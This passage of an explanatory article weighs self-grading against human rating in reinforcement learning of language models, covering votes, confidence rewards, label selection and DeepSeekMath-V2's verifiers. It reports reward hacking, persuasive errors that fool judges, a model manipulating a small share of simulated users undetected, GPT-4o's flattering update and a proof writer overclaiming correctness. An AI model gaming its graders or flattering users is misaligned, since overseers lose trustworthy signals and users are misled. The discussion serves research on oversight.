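Training on wrong answers can also improve a model's answers to other problems. He and colleagues took six problems on which the attempt with the highest confidence reward was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Two problems that weren't used in training went from wrong to right. An exploit can also remain narrow and hard to find. In the study of simulated users, a model that learned to manipulate 2 percent of them scored no differently on sycophancy benchmarks.

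These voting and confidence experiments measured accuracy at mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to get high scores from its own judge would also mislead a user or tamper with a software test. The persuasive errors in Zhou's study convinced other judges, but those judges were grading the same kind of question. To test for wider effects, researchers could train separate copies of one model on its own verdicts, its own votes and true answers, then compare them on unrelated tasks where cheating is possible.

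### The case for self-grading

Some argue that self-grading is safer because its failures are obvious. A self-graded model that exploits its reward stops working, its developers notice, and they don't release it. A model that has learned to persuade people seems better to everyone who checks it, so it is more likely to be released.

This is most convincing for votes and confidence scores in long runs. Nobody would release a model that replies "espionage" and a boxed 1. But exploitation doesn't always destroy performance. Zhou's self-judging model remained about as accurate while its pass rate rose. Coherent labels that follow a popular misconception could make an assistant wrong about that subject without making it less useful for others.

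Early stopping weakens the argument further, because everyone would notice the collapse and a sensible developer would keep the version from before it. In the earlier example of 100 questions, that version gives the right answer to 65 and the same wrong answer every time to the other 35. These confident errors are harder to notice than they were before training, when someone who asked one of the 35 questions twice might have received two different answers and become suspicious.

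Developers also need labels to compare the model's answers with. Without them, they can recognise gibberish but not a slow fall in accuracy. Self-grading is most attractive for tasks that have no labels, where developers would probably notice the boxed 1 but not the 35 confident mistakes.

Noticing a problem doesn't always prevent a release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users liked it in tests, even though some testers had doubts. A self-graded model that did well in similar user tests could be released for the same reason.

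People sometimes notice failures that arise under human ratings. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update after three days, although it had already reached the public. Flattery is easier to spot than a faulty program that passes every test a rater thinks of.

Model judges can produce obvious failures too. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of the model opened with the same line. The reference judge, which compared two stories at a time, still rated them highly. A person who read ten in a row would notice the repetition.

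The argument therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a long run on votes or confidence scores is less likely than one graded by people to end with a harmful model that everyone likes. The argument is weaker for a run that stops at the right moment, and weaker still for self-judging and coherence labelling.

### The case for keeping people

The opposing argument is that people supply things a model can't. Someone who prefers poems about the sun can say so, but coherence labelling can't reveal that preference. People can also object to what a model does, and nobody independent is left to do that if the model both writes and grades the answers.

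Models can predict some preferences from what they have read. In the survey experiments, coherent labels often worked about as well as a group's real answers, though not for every country. One person's unusual taste would be harder to predict than a country's most common opinion. Even a correct prediction doesn't mean anyone has agreed to the result.

People have limited power to object to reward hacking. Raters usually finish their work before reinforcement learning begins, and a reward model trained on their judgements then scores outputs they have never seen. They can object only if the developers show them those outputs and they recognise what is wrong. In the 2024 study, after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance when choosing between two answers about a passage.

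The best reason to keep people involved in grading is that their judgment is independent of the model's training. A model can discover a human rater's blind spots during training, but training can't create new ones by changing the rater, as it can when a model grades itself. Still, an independent rating is useful only if it contains some information about the truth, and on the blog task people did little better than chance.

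This suggests that people's role should depend on the question. They are the best source on what they want, and they can try out a model and report harm, but they shouldn't be the only check on facts they can't verify. To check that a model interprets people's instructions as intended, Wen and colleagues suggest scalable oversight, which means techniques that let people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided. Dividing responsibilities this way then depends on how well those techniques work.

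### Buying a few labels

If developers can afford some true answers, they need to decide which questions to spend them on. *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes choosing the questions on which the vote is most misleading. It measures this by the distance between the advantages from true labels and those from votes:

$$s = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}}\rVert_2$$

On the coat question, with the advantages divided by their standard deviation, true labels give +1.73 to the correct attempt and −0.58 to each of the other three. Votes give the same numbers with the signs reversed. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 4, the largest possible for four attempts. Buying the true label therefore replaces a wrong update with a correct one. If all four attempts had been wrong and two of them had agreed, true labels would have given every attempt an advantage of zero, and the distance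 would have been 2. Buying the label would then only have removed the wrong update.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the distance from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their length. At each step, the method obtains labels for 20 percent of the questions. It keeps the votes that seem most reliable and drops the remaining questions. This table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

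| Qwen3 model | Before training | Votes only | Votes plus 20% random labels | Method with 20% chosen labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Randomly chosen labels hardly helped, because the wrong votes on the other questions still misled the model. Choosing labels well was only part of the solution, since the 8B model reached just 39.5 percent when the researchers used the actual distance to choose but kept all the other votes. Training on only the randomly labelled questions also worked better than adding votes on the rest.

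The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint also takes labels. The method also assumes someone can supply a true answer when asked, so it reduces the work of human checking but doesn't extend it to questions nobody can answer.

### How laboratories combine rewards

Developers often combine several kinds of reward, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), citing 2026 work from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi, lists style, consistency and length as things developers might reward besides correctness. It also warns that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

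In the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the laboratory trained a reward model using coherence labelling instead of human labels, though people still wrote the description of what counted as a good answer. On ordinary chat, the assistant learned about 2.5 times as fast from this reward model as from one trained on human labels. Faster learning isn't necessarily better, since a reward that is easy to earn may also be easy to exploit.

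In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a mixed design for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They first trained a verifier using human grades. Mathematicians scored each proof in a sample 0 if it was fatally flawed, 0.5 if it had minor errors or 1 if it was complete. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs.

The verifier could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw, so the mathematicians also graded its explanations. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to check whether the flaws were real. When this check was added to the reward, the average quality of the explanations, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

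The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this model tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore also rewarded it for assessing its own work accurately. If the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gives itself and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless and $m$ is 1. Claiming that it is perfect earns nothing, while admitting that it is worthless earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore has a reason to report its mistakes and a stronger reason to fix them, as long as the verifier can see them.

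As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received full marks. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely. Spot checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

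The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to human experts who graded its proofs. This is good evidence that a model can learn to assess its own work well enough to improve it. But people taught both the verifier and the meta-verifier what counts as a flaw, so it isn't evidence that self-grading works without human teaching.

The automatic labels can also let persuasive errors through. If the verifier misses a proof's mistake every time, the proof enters the next round of training labeled as perfect, and the verifier learns to accept that mistake. Repeated checking reduces this risk when misses are random, but not when the verifier consistently misses the same kind of mistake. The proof writer starts from a copy of the verifier, so it may well miss the same mistakes. Experts could catch them in proofs for competition problems,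 but would find it harder in proofs that few people can follow.
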